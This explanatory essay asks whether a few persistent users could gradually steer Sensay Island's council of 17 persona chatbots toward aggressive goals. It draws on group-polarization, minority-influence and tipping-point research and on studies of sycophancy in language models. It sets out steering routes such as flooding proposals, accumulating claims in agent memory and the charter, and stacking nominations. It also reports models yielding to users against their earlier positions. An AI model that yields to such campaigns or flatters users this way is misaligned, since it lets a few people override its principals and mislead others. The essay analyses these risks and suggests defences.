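# Can a Few Users Gradually Steer a Council of AI Agents Toward Aggressive Goals?

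## The question, and an AI council that raises it

Sensay Island is a micronation, a self-declared country that no state recognises, on a 3.4-square-kilometre island in Palawan province in the Philippines. Its government is a cabinet of 17 chatbots that play historical figures. The British company Sensay, which sells AI replicas of people, announced the project in June 2025. *Sensay Island is world's first AI-governed nation* (Palamountain, 2025) lists Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister, Sun Tzu as defence minister, Nelson Mandela as justice minister and Mahatma Gandhi as ethics adviser. Under the company's plan, people anywhere can register as "e-residents" and propose policies online, and the cabinet debates each proposal in public and votes on it.

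Sensay's founder, Dan Thomson, told CNN Travel in May 2026 that the biggest risk of this arrangement was someone suggesting that the council should be "fierce, and powerful, and conquering", with a "Caesar-type character" coming in to capture more land. He also thought it "extremely unlikely" that the island would acquire weapons and attack its neighbours (McBride, *He declared a new country governed by AI*). He said he did not know how a campaign of that kind would turn out and was fascinated to find out.

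His worry applies to more than one island. A council here is a group of AI agents that discuss a proposal and then vote or agree on it. Each agent is a language model that plays a set character. The question is whether a few persistent users could gradually steer such a group toward aggressive goals, meaning gaining territory, power or advantage by threat or force. Steering an agent means changing what it favours through what users write to it. The users don't need a password or access to the system that runs the agents.

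A blunt request for an invasion will probably fail, since companies train their models to refuse violent requests, and Thomson himself complains that the models avoid controversial topics. The effect of gradual steering, through a long run of modest requests that each go slightly further than the last, is harder to predict. Psychologists have found that discussion can push a human group further in the direction its members already leaned, and that a few consistent dissenters can move a majority. Users have also talked public chatbots into hostility. No known study has tested persistent users, several agents in character, stored memory and repeated votes together.

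### What is established about the island

Most of the public information about Sensay Island comes from Sensay, and two basic facts remain unverified. The first is whether the company owns the land. TechRadar's *This island is getting the world’s first AI government* and other outlets reported that Sensay had bought the island, formerly called Cheron Island. But Thomson spoke of a lease and development rights when he talked to CNN, and he did not respond when asked to confirm what documents he held. Palawan's government did not comment.

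A lease fits Philippine law better than a purchase. Gulf News explains that the constitution reserves land ownership for citizens and for corporations that are at least 60% Filipino-owned. Foreigners may lease private land for up to 99 years under the Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12252*, which dates from September 2025, three months after Sensay announced its island.

It is also unclear whether the council has begun its work. In an interview for Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025), Thomson described the procedure in the present tense and said that Churchill had "won a vote" over Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, in a debate about who should sit on the council. If he is right, some voting had taken place by September 2025, though he did not say who voted. Eight months later he told CNN that he hoped to start the experiment with e-residents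 "this summer", and that the residency programme would open in 2027. By then about 12,000 people had registered an interest, and the island's only resident was a groundskeeper.

The Slovak article *Projekt Sensay necháva umelú inteligenciu spravovať štát* (Herda, 2026), published on 23 June, still presented the project as an experiment that might bring revolutionary results. As of early December 2026, no press report describes e-residents submitting proposals or the council voting for anything aggressive. Sensay Island is therefore useful as a published design but provides no results.

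Piotr Pietruszewski-Gil, a volunteer from the micronation scene who now calls himself the project manager, told McBride that the aim was to hand as much as possible to AI, and that an AI government should not cross lines that humans had often crossed. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called this "an absolutely ridiculous claim". She pointed to harm AI was already doing, citing a feature of the chatbot Grok that produced "nudified" images and young people who took their own lives after using such technologies. She also objected that a single company with a single founder had set out to make something democratic. She called the founding principles "deeply anti-democratic" and considered any further mechanisms performative.

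Thomson replied that anyone can nominate a replacement for a cabinet member. A vote follows, and Sensay then creates the new character. He would not rule out particular nominees either. If the experiment ended with Stalin running the government, alongside Mussolini, Hitler and Genghis Khan, then that was the experiment. In 2025 he had told Tech.eu that "We don't want an 'AI Hitler,' obviously". The remarks are compatible only if he means that he would not install such a figure himself but would let residents do it. Nelson complains that the founder has too much power. But Thomson also says that he stays "hands-off" to minimise bias, and the more he does so, the more the outcome depends on the people who join and keep writing.

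### How a language model sits on a council

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text should continue. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it act over several steps, with standing instructions and sometimes tools. A persona is the character the model plays.

Journalists generally write that Sensay "trained" its replicas on the writings and speeches of the people they represent. That word can cover three techniques:

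1. The developer writes instructions ("You are Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic and head of state"), and the software places them ahead of everything else the model reads.
2. The software looks up relevant passages from the figure's works and inserts them beside the question.
3. The developer trains the model further on those works, which changes the numerical weights inside it.

Thomson describes an "AI brain" with layers of reasoning, knowledge retrieval and personality, which suggests at least the lookup technique. The choice of technique matters for steering. If a persona consists of instructions and inserted passages, the model reads it as text alongside whatever users write. A persona trained into the weights doesn't depend on such text in the same way, though what users write can still push the model away from it.

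Each character is played by a general-purpose model with its own habits. The historical Churchill despised Gandhi, but when CNN asked Sensay's Churchill about him, it acknowledged having "had our differences" and praised principles larger than old disagreements. Thomson says this is deliberate, since the replicas are supposed to reproduce a figure's large-scale judgement without the grudges. The answer also sounds much like an ordinary polite chatbot's. When the conversation turned to whether it could govern as well as a human, the same persona spoke openly as an AI that lacked the "human spark". A warlike name is therefore weak evidence that a council member will vote aggressively, and a gentle name may be no better a guide. Models can also move away from their assigned character during a conversation, an effect called persona drift.

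The context is all the text a model can use when it writes its next reply: the persona instructions, any inserted documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. The model relies only on this text and on what training left in its weights, so in a new session with an empty context, it has no access to last week's argument.

Memory is the usual remedy. The software saves text from earlier sessions and puts it back into the context later. For example, the agent ColonistOne is a Claude Opus model that runs in a terminal program and keeps its memory files on its owner's machine, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* (2026). Such files are ordinary text that a person can read, edit or delete, and anything that gets into them will be in the agent's context next time.

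Published accounts of Sensay's procedure differ slightly. Thomson told McBride that, under the constitution, the agents make their points, review one another's and then vote. A passage from the island's website, quoted in VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?*, describes each agent giving a view from its field and a "consensus protocol" combining these views into a decision, with no mention of a vote. Boutique Hotel News' *World’s first AI island to open in the Philippines* reports that the public votes alongside the cabinet. To see how a round would probably run in Thomson's version, suppose an e-resident proposes that the island should patrol the waters of a neighbouring islet and turn away fishing boats.

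1. The software copies the proposal into 17 contexts, one for each agent, below the persona instructions and any memory.
2. Each agent writes a statement. Sun Tzu discusses the strategic position, Wangari Maathai the fish stocks.
3. The software copies the statements into every context, and each agent writes a reply to the others.
4. Each agent votes with the whole exchange in view, and the software counts.
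5. The software stores the outcome, and perhaps a summary of the debate, for later rounds.

By the fourth step, each agent has read the proposal once in the resident's words, then up to 17 statements and 17 replies that discuss it. Even agents that oppose the patrols write about them. If the proposal uses the phrase "our waters", there is a fair chance that much of the debate will too.

### Four routes for what users write

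A proposal is the broadest way to influence the council, because every agent reads it. An e-resident who submits one puts the same words before all 17 members just as they are about to decide. In a human cabinet, a lobbyist has to win over ministers one at a time, and between meetings those ministers talk to their families, read newspapers and forget much of what they heard.

Members of the public can already talk privately with individual cabinet members on Sensay's website. Whether these chats can affect the council depends on how the agents' memory works, which the company has not described in its interviews. Suppose a user spends a month persuading the Sun Tzu agent that the island is under siege. If the software saves nothing between chats, this has no effect on the council. But if the agent uses the same memory for chatting and voting, it will have a month of these claims in memory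 when the council debates. Privacy helps a patient user because the Gandhi agent is not there to object and other residents cannot see the conversation.

A user's text can also enter an agent's memory or training and outlast the session in which it was written. Thomson's personal assistant, "Dan Bot", was listening during his CNN interview, and he says it is trained on everything it hears. There is no evidence that the cabinet learns from e-residents in this way. But its charter, which an AI drafted and the council debates and refines, could serve as a shared memory. According to Boutique Hotel News, successful proposals also become part of the constitution. If agents read that document before each vote, every proposal that a persistent user gets passed becomes a standing instruction. A user could then cite a mild clause about defending the island's interests, adopted in March, to support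 a bolder proposal in June. Changes made by further training on users' text would be harder to find and reverse than these, because they would be in the model's weights rather than in a readable document.

Nominating new members works by changing who votes, so users don't have to persuade any agent of anything about war. If a simple majority decides, nine of the 17 seats are enough, and each new member may have a say in admitting the next. The published accounts don't give the threshold for such votes or specify who can take part. Thomson spoke of Stalin, but users trying to steer the council would more likely nominate respected conquerors, one at a time and on separate pretexts. Somebody also has to write the instructions for each new persona, so a nominator who supplies a flattering description of a candidate's resolve might influence the persona's character as well as the council's choice.

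### Why a small minority of users can fill the room

A group's share of the residents tells us little about its influence inside the council, because the agents read text, and a few residents could write most of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 120 of Thomson's 12,000 registered residents each submit one proposal a month, while ten determined users each submit one a day. The ten make up 0.08% of those registered, but in a 30-day month they write 300 of the 420 proposals, or 71%. Press accounts of Sensay Island mention no limit on how often an e-resident may submit.

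A council of 17 also looks more robust than it may be. Suppose an aggressive proposal has a one-in-five chance of winning over any given agent. If the 17 decided independently, the chance of nine or more votes in favour would be

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{17-k}\approx 0.003,$$

or about one in 390. If instead all 17 were one model under different names and reacted to the text identically, the chance would be the full one in five. Real councils should fall somewhere between these extremes, because different personas do produce different answers. Where they fall depends partly on whether the seats share an underlying model, which the coverage of Sensay Island does not reveal. Discussion before the vote could then pull the agents together or spread them apart.

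Sensay's design includes several human checks. Pietruszewski-Gil screens the residency applications, and applicants state their profession and motives on a form, which will stop careless applicants but is unlikely to stop a patient one. A "Human Override Assembly" of nine elected residents can also intervene. VICE gives the grounds for this as "existential risks" and actions that "fundamentally contradict human values", and the Greek newspaper To Vima adds that the assembly can overturn the council's decisions. Nine people would be a real check on a sudden vote for war, but they are less suited to catching a gradual shift in which no single decision looks existential and each one resembles the last. The assembly also has no evident electorate, because the residency programme has yet to open. Once it does, a small and active group could campaign for those seats too.

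The last check is that people have to carry the decisions out. Thomson finds this awkward because it is hard to recruit someone impartial who will follow every decision to the letter. He expects people's role to shrink as the agents get crypto wallets and bank cards and start hiring contractors themselves. At present, an aggressive vote on Sensay Island would be a paragraph on a website, but agents with a budget could pay contractors to act on it.

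### Hostile words, hostile votes and hostile dispositions

If a campaign of this kind appears to work, any of three things may have changed, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The agents may produce hostile words, but a transcript full of threats does not establish that the council would choose force. A model playing Sun Tzu that writes a speech about striking first is roughly following its instructions, and the speech may have no connection with how it votes. Hostile words are the easiest result to obtain and to photograph, so they tend to make the news. They can also do damage themselves, by frightening people or by filling the other agents' contexts with belligerent language.

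A hostile vote is a recorded choice in favour of an aggressive proposal. It doesn't require hostile words. The council could approve the fishing patrols in neutral administrative language, having accepted a description of them as conservation. The vote is what matters to people on the next island. But it is a single decision on one question, made with one particular debate in view, and the council might reject a differently worded proposal the next morning.

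A hostile disposition is a tendency to choose aggressively across many situations, and detecting one takes a stricter test. The tester clears the agent's context to remove the earlier debate, then asks it about matters the campaign never touched, such as a trade dispute, a border survey or an insult from a foreign minister. An identical agent that never met the campaigners answers the same questions. The difference between how often the two agents pick the aggressive option measures the change. If a difference remains after the context is cleared, the users have changed something that will affect the council's next decision, rather than only influencing one conversation.

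Memory complicates this test because clearing an agent's context does not clear its memory. An agent might choose aggressively in every new session while its saved notes describe the neighbours as enemies, then return to normal once someone deletes the file, with the underlying model unchanged throughout. The neighbours would still face an aggressive system while the file existed, because that system includes the model's persona, notes and constitution. A careful experiment would therefore run the new questions twice, with the memory and without it. The first run would show whether the deployed agent has become more aggressive, and the second would show whether the change goes deeper than its notes. Nominations also require a comparison at the level of the whole council, because replacing nine members with conquerors would probably make its votes hostile on every new question even though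 no agent's disposition had changed.

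## Human groups: polarization, persistent minorities and tipping points

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the common belief that committees are more cautious than their members. He gave management students written dilemmas. In one, an engineer with a secure but modestly paid job could move to a new company that might fail, and each student stated the lowest odds of success at which he would advise the move. The students then discussed the dilemmas in small groups and agreed on an answer to each. On the whole, the groups accepted lower odds of success than their members had alone. Researchers named this the "risky shift", but they soon found dilemmas on which groups turned more cautious, so a general taste for risk could not explain the shift.

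Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni offered a broader account in 1969. They asked French secondary-school students about President de Gaulle, whom the students on average liked, and about Americans, whom on average they did not. After discussion, the groups liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. Although neither question involved risk, the groups moved further in the direction their members already leaned, as in Stoner's experiment. Psychologists now call this group polarization, although the group moves as a whole rather than splitting into two camps. According to a research guide from EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni found the effect likely on subjects that people care about. A group can even end up more extreme than any member was at the start, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*.

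A later study in Colorado showed the same thing with political opinions. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie describe how 63 citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of mostly liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Their second account, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), adds that opinions within the groups also became more alike. Both changes appeared in anonymous statements, so the participants were probably not just saying what their group wanted to hear. The sample was small, and the organisers had deliberately put like-minded people together.

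Polarization depends on how members lean on the particular question they are discussing. Stoner's method produced bolder groups on one dilemma and more cautious groups on another. Discussion should therefore make a peaceful council more peaceful only on questions where its members already lean toward peace. A cabinet that includes Gandhi and Mandela might oppose conquest in general and still lean slightly toward protecting fish stocks. If its agents behaved like the people in these experiments, a proposal to patrol a neighbour's waters, presented as conservation, could gain support during the debate.

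### Why discussion makes views more extreme

Two explanations for group polarization have lasted. One is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favor, and the other is that they compare themselves with the rest of the group and shift their positions to be seen favorably. In his 1986 review of the experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes occur and that hearing new arguments tends to have the larger effect.

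The first is the theory of persuasive arguments. Before a discussion, each member knows only some of the reasons on either side. Suppose there are six good reasons to reject the fishing patrols and two to accept them, and each member starts with two of the six and one of the two. Each member's reasons then favour rejection by two to one. Once everyone has shared what they know, each member has all eight reasons, and the ratio is three to one. The group has become firmer because its pool of arguments was lopsided and each member had seen only part of it.

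The second explanation is social comparison. People like to think that they hold an admired quality at least as strongly as those around them. A member who considers herself unusually peaceful discovers that everyone else is about as peaceful as she is, and takes a stronger position to stay ahead. Learning where the others stand is enough to cause this shift, even if she hears no new arguments.

Psychologists argued for years about whether the second explanation, social comparison, was necessary. Sanders and Baron wrote in 1977 that comparison motivates the shifts and arguments only help them along. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* countered that arguments alone were enough. Ordinary polarization experiments could not separate the two theories, because both make the same prediction when most members lean one way. Their predictions differ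 when a group starts out evenly divided. Comparison should drive the two halves further apart, whereas exchanging arguments should bring them together, since each half hears reasons it had lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. The halves moved strongly toward each other. The whole group also polarized as usual, but this effect was small relative to the depolarization.

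Both theories predict that a peaceful group left to itself will grow more peaceful, but they differ on how someone could reverse this. If arguments cause the shift, a campaigner has to supply new reasons for force, because repeating old ones adds little. If comparison causes it, changing the members' impression of what other people admire may be enough. For example, members could mistake a stream of proposals from ten users for the mood of 12,000 residents.

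Repeating a view may also make it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and heard others speak about it. Members' views became more extreme when they expressed them repeatedly, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members took up one another's arguments. A procedure in which every member makes a statement and then a reply, as in Thomson's description of his cabinet, gives members plenty of opportunity to do both.

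The direction in which a group shifts can depend on which side is easier to argue, as well as on the group's starting lean. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 citizens in total. Juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had favoured before the discussion. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes higher awards easier to argue for than lower ones. Security debates may have a similar asymmetry, because a speaker who warns of an attack can describe it vividly, while a speaker for restraint has to defend not acting. If so, a mild lean toward peace would protect a council less than the polarization experiments suggest, though none of these studies tested this.

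### Moderated discussion with balanced information

The most extensive evidence against routine polarization comes from Deliberative Polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers recruit a sample of citizens, give them information on both sides of an issue and have them discuss it in small moderated groups. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, analysed 21 of these events, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They placed attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the polarization of each group as

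$$P = (\bar A_{\text{after}} - \bar A_{\text{before}})\times S,$$

where $\bar A$ is the group's average attitude and $S$ is +1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A positive $P$ means that the group moved toward the nearer extreme. Across the whole collection, Luskin and colleagues found no routine or strong polarization, and if anything a faint movement toward the middle.

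Their explanation is that discussion affects people in two ways. Members seek approval and avoid disagreement, which pushes a group toward its nearer extreme. They also weigh the merits of the arguments, which should bring them closer to the view they would hold with full information. That view may be more moderate or more extreme than their original one, depending on what shaped their opinions beforehand. People who have relied on one-sided news sources will tend to moderate their views when they hear the other side. Sunstein (2000), whose essay did much to popularise the idea of group polarization, accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive materials that present competing claims.

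Even like-minded groups may not have to polarize. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) cites recent work in which such groups became less extreme when the discussion had the right structure. Fulay and Roy also built a tool that listens to a discussion and writes comments in the voices of absent people, and tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Some of the comments were in the voices of local business owners, and students later put questions about the cost to small firms on their list for an expert panel. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure polarization, so it shows only that an absent viewpoint can get onto the agenda this way.

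Two differences limit how far the Deliberative Polls apply to a council. First, poll participants do not have to reach a decision together, whereas the Colorado groups tried to agree on a position. Luskin and colleagues warn that collective decision-making may alter the effects of discussion. Second, the polls use balanced briefings, whereas a proposal to an AI cabinet comes from the person who wants it passed. Thomson's description of the procedure includes neither a moderator nor a brief for the other side. Both would be easy to add, and the polls are the strongest evidence from human groups that they would help.

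### Two people who call blue slides green

Polarization strengthens the view that most members already hold. Users who want to turn a peaceful council aggressive need the majority to adopt the minority's view, which psychologists call minority influence. Moscovici studied this because earlier research had mostly examined conformity, in which people change their answers to match others in the group. Conformity could not explain how someone like Galileo, who had neither a majority nor authority behind him, persuaded others.

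In 1969 he, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux ran the field's best-known experiment. The participants, 172 women according to the teaching site tutor2u, believed they were in a study of colour perception. They sat in groups of six and named aloud the colours of 36 slides, which were all blue and differed only in brightness. Two of the six worked for the experimenters. These two called every slide green in one condition, and 24 green and 12 blue in another. A colour test beforehand had shown everyone that all six had normal vision, so nobody could dismiss the odd answers as colour blindness.

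*Minority Influence*, a 2016 handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, gives the results and those of a 1976 experiment in which Moscovici and Lage also tried majorities of four against two. The table shows how often the real participants said "green".

| Who called the slides green | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six, every time | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Two of six, inconsistently | 1.25% | 0.75% |
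| Four of six, every time | not tested | 40.16% |
| Four of six, inconsistently | not tested | 12.07% |
| Nobody (control group) | 0.25% | 1.22% |

An 8.42% rate over 36 slides is about three answers per person, and the participants still answered correctly more than nine times out of ten. An inconsistent minority had almost no effect. In 1976, a consistent majority had four times the effect of a consistent minority.

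Afterwards, another experimenter tested the women one at a time in what looked like an unrelated study, asking them to name the colour of disks ranging from blue to green. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, recall that women who had sat with the consistent minority used "green" for disks that people usually see as closer to blue. The shift was larger among women who had never said "green" in the group. Moscovici and Personnaz acknowledge that the women may have used the word more readily because they had heard it so often, without seeing anything differently.

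### Why consistency matters, and why the effect often stays private

In Moscovici's explanation, people at first take a deviant answer for a mistake. If the dissenters keep giving it and seem confident and unwilling to compromise, it becomes harder to dismiss as a mistake, so the others look at the slide again to find out what the dissenters could be seeing. By contrast, someone who disagrees with a majority mostly wonders why they differ from the group and pays less attention to the slide. People avoid agreeing with a minority aloud because that would make them deviants too. But they have examined the question, so their judgement may change later, in private.

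Several experiments in Butera and colleagues' chapter refine this. Dissenters do not persuade by repetition alone. In a 1974 study, dissenters who called the bright slides "green" and the dim ones "green-blue", or the reverse, had more influence than dissenters who said "green" every time, apparently because the varied answers followed a rule. Gabriel Mugny gave people texts by environmentalist, antimilitarist and xenophobic minorities. Texts that held to their position but softened it on some points ("rather" in favour instead of "absolutely") generally changed people's openly stated opinions more than rigid texts did. A rigid minority that readers see as dogmatic can even push them the other way. Minorities also lose their influence when people have a ready explanation for the disagreement. When Mugny told participants that a task involved optical illusions, the minority had no effect of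 either kind.

If agents responded like these participants, demanding an invasion every day would be about the worst method a user could choose. A more effective campaigner would hold to one principle, apply it to new cases and concede details. The optical-illusion result also suggests a defence, since members who know in advance that an organised group is writing many of the proposals have a reason to discount them.

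Researchers disagree about how much of the influence is private. In the 1980 experiment, Moscovici and Personnaz tried to show that a minority could change perception itself. After looking at a blue slide, people briefly see a yellow-orange afterimage on a white screen, and after a green slide they see a red-purple one. The researchers showed blue slides to 46 students, each paired with a confederate who called the slides green. Students who believed that only 18.2% of earlier participants agreed with the confederate tended to report afterimages closer to red-purple, most reliably after she had left the room. This did not happen among students who believed that 81.8% agreed with her.

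Other laboratories could not confirm this difference between majorities and minorities. One replication found the same shift with both, and another found it only among participants who suspected a trick. Robin Martin then noticed that the original slide let through a lot of green light. With a purer blue, the afterimages shifted in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is that people look harder at the slide when they hear a strange answer, whether it comes from a majority or a minority.

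The broader claim has better support. In 1994, Wendy Wood and four colleagues combined 97 experiments on minority influence and found that minorities generally change private and indirect answers more than public ones. They did not find support for Moscovici's prediction that majorities produce only public compliance. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) describes the synthesis as covering opinion minorities under controlled laboratory conditions. In a 2003 study of how people define drugs, a minority's influence on participants' underlying ideas was still measurable ten days later.

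Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, doubted that minority influence needed a separate theory. They described any group's influence as the product of its strength, its immediacy (how close it is) and its size, with each extra member adding less than the one before. The public answers in the table fit this well, since four people moved the others far more than two did. It is harder to see how such a rule would explain a minority that changes few public answers but more private ones.

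Because a minority can change members' private views before it changes their votes, a council's vote count could show that influence late. Human members might be slowly moving toward the minority's view even while it keeps losing 14–3. This could happen among AI agents only if the software saves something between sessions. The follow-up colour test in effect measured disposition, because each participant answered new questions alone.

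### How many committed members it takes

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a minority has to be before it takes over completely, which none of the colour experiments was designed to do. They studied 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

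The attempt failed in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members. On average, only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end, and in the long run the converts went back to the old one. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, a majority of the other players adopted the new name. Where the share was 25–27%, between 72% and 100% of them did. In one pair of groups, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had a single additional confederate.

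In a council of 17, a 25% threshold would mean five members, since four are only 23.5%. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal. Their game differs from a council debate, because its players had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they failed to match. A council member who votes against a war loses nothing by being outvoted and presumably cares about the decision. Centola and colleagues also modeled players biased toward the old convention and found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but a bias toward a familiar name is a poor proxy for an objection to killing people.

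A lower and widely quoted threshold comes from a mathematical model. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues imagine a population in which everyone starts with opinion B, except for a fraction $p$ who hold opinion A and never change. The model then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker voices an opinion that he or she holds.
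2. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, he or she adds it and now holds both.
3. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other opinion and keep only that one. Committed members ignore this rule and the previous one.

Someone who holds B thus needs to hear A twice in succession to become a convert. Write $n_B$ for the share of people who hold only B, $n_A$ for the converts to A and $n_{AB}$ for those who hold both. For a very large population the share of B-holders changes at the rate

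$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} = -n_A n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}n_B - p\,n_B.$$

The last term represents the steady loss that committed members cause, and the two positive terms represent undecided people returning to B. While $p$ is small, these returns offset the losses, and most people stay with B indefinitely. At $p = 9.79\%$, the returns can no longer offset the losses, and the share of the population holding only B drops from about 65% just below that point to zero just above it.

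Two committed members out of 17 (11.8%) would exceed this threshold, but the threshold is less sharp in small groups. In any finite population the committed side eventually wins, and the threshold marks where winning goes from slow to fast. Below it, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of people, so in a large society the wait is practically endless. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically. With only 17 members, the wait below the threshold is much shorter, and even one committed member might succeed within a feasible number of rounds.

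The assumptions behind the 10% prediction all favour the minority. People can change their minds without penalty, the two opinions are equally attractive, and only one side has members who never yield. A cabinet with a Gandhi persona that always rejects violence would violate the last assumption. Centola and colleagues' results also conflict with the prediction. In their model, people remember about 12 past encounters and choose the name that has worked best, which gives a threshold of 24.3% for large populations. The threshold is lower when people remember fewer encounters.

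Later work reports a range of thresholds. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention (2021)* cites variants of Xie and colleagues' model with thresholds from 10% to 40%, depending on how strongly individuals are committed. It also mentions observations of abrupt change that a few tens of people may have set off. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping (2026)* gives a typical threshold of 20–30% for social conventions, depending on network structure and how people think. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations (2024)* reports that committed minorities can also tip populations of language models, at a threshold that varies with the convention.

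### How strongly members hold to their starting view

Three members of a 17-seat council make up 17.6%, above one threshold and below the other. To say what they could achieve, it helps to have a model in which members are attached to what they originally thought. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published one in 1990. In its simplest form, each member's new opinion is a mixture of the group's current average and the member's own starting opinion:

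$$x_i(t+1) = s\,\bar x(t) + (1-s)\,x_i(0).$$

The number $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how open members are to influence. At $s = 0$ they keep their starting positions, and at $s = 1$ they disregard those positions and adopt the average.

Put 17 members on a scale from −3 (peaceful) to +3 (expansionist). Fourteen start at −1, mildly peaceful, and three stay at +3 whatever happens. The first average is (14 × −1 + 3 × 3)/17, or about −0.29. With $s = 0.5$, each of the 14 moves to halfway between that average and −1, which is −0.65. The next two rounds take them to −0.50 and −0.44, and they come to rest at −0.4. In general, they settle at

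$$x = \frac{26s-17}{17-14s},$$

which passes zero when $s$ is about 0.65. The last column of the table shows how many committed members, in place of the three, it would take to bring the rest above zero.

| Openness $s$ | Where the 14 settle | Committed members needed to bring the rest above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.72 | 14 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | +0.17 | 3 |
| 0.9 | +1.45 | 1 |
| 1 | +3 | 1 |

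If members vote for an aggressive proposal whenever their opinion is above zero, the same three hardliners lose 14–3 at $s = 0.5$ and win unanimously at $s = 0.9$. The size of the minority matters much less here than how firmly the other members hold to their initial views. In the 10% model, those other members have no lasting attachment to their initial views, which is one reason its threshold is so low.

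Because the rule only averages members' positions, it cannot produce polarization. Without the three hardliners, the other 14 members would stay at −1, whereas the people in Colorado became more extreme. The rule also treats all members as equally open to persuasion and equally influential. Persistent users, unlike the three hardliners, don't have seats. They come closest to the example if they get three conquerors nominated to the cabinet, or if their proposals bring the same +3 position into every debate.

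In an AI council, the fixed persona instructions could anchor agents to their starting views, and memory could weaken that anchor. Suppose $s = 0.5$ and the 14 end the first debate at −0.4, still opposed. If the software saves that position and the agents start the next debate from it, the same three hardliners bring them to +0.11. A third debate takes them to +0.54, and with enough repetitions they approach +3. The drift continues because each debate begins from a slightly more aggressive view, even though the members still give that starting view half the weight.

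## One model under sustained pressure: sycophancy and accumulated examples

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, the same three hardliners lost 14–3 or won unanimously, depending on how open the other members were to influence. Several recent benchmarks measure something close to that openness in a single language model by recording how long it holds its position while one user keeps disagreeing. Most of these benchmarks test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or its own earlier position.

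### Why training rewards agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced part of the cause to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

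Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to describe the answers in one such dataset and estimated how each affected people's choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, but both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

A small bias in people's choices can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the idealised version of the method, training changes the probability of each reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

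$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. They prove that agreement with a false belief increases exactly when $e^{\beta r}$ is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones.

Suppose a model agrees with some false claim 20% of the time before this training, and agreeing replies always score one point more than corrections. After training, it will agree 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 2$. But if it started out agreeing only once in a thousand times, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at $\beta = 2$. Training therefore increases agreement most where the model could have gone either way. It would do little to make an agent endorse open conquest if the agent almost never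 did so before, but it could have more effect on the agent's view of the fishing patrols, which may be less settled.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) regrades three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The data contain pressure to agree, but its strength varies with the subject, how open the user seemed and how the raters worked.

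### How many turns a model holds out

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. Their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, has two measures. Turn of Flip is the average turn at which a model first abandons the expected position, so a model that never abandons it scores about five. Number of Flip counts how often the model reverses its position.

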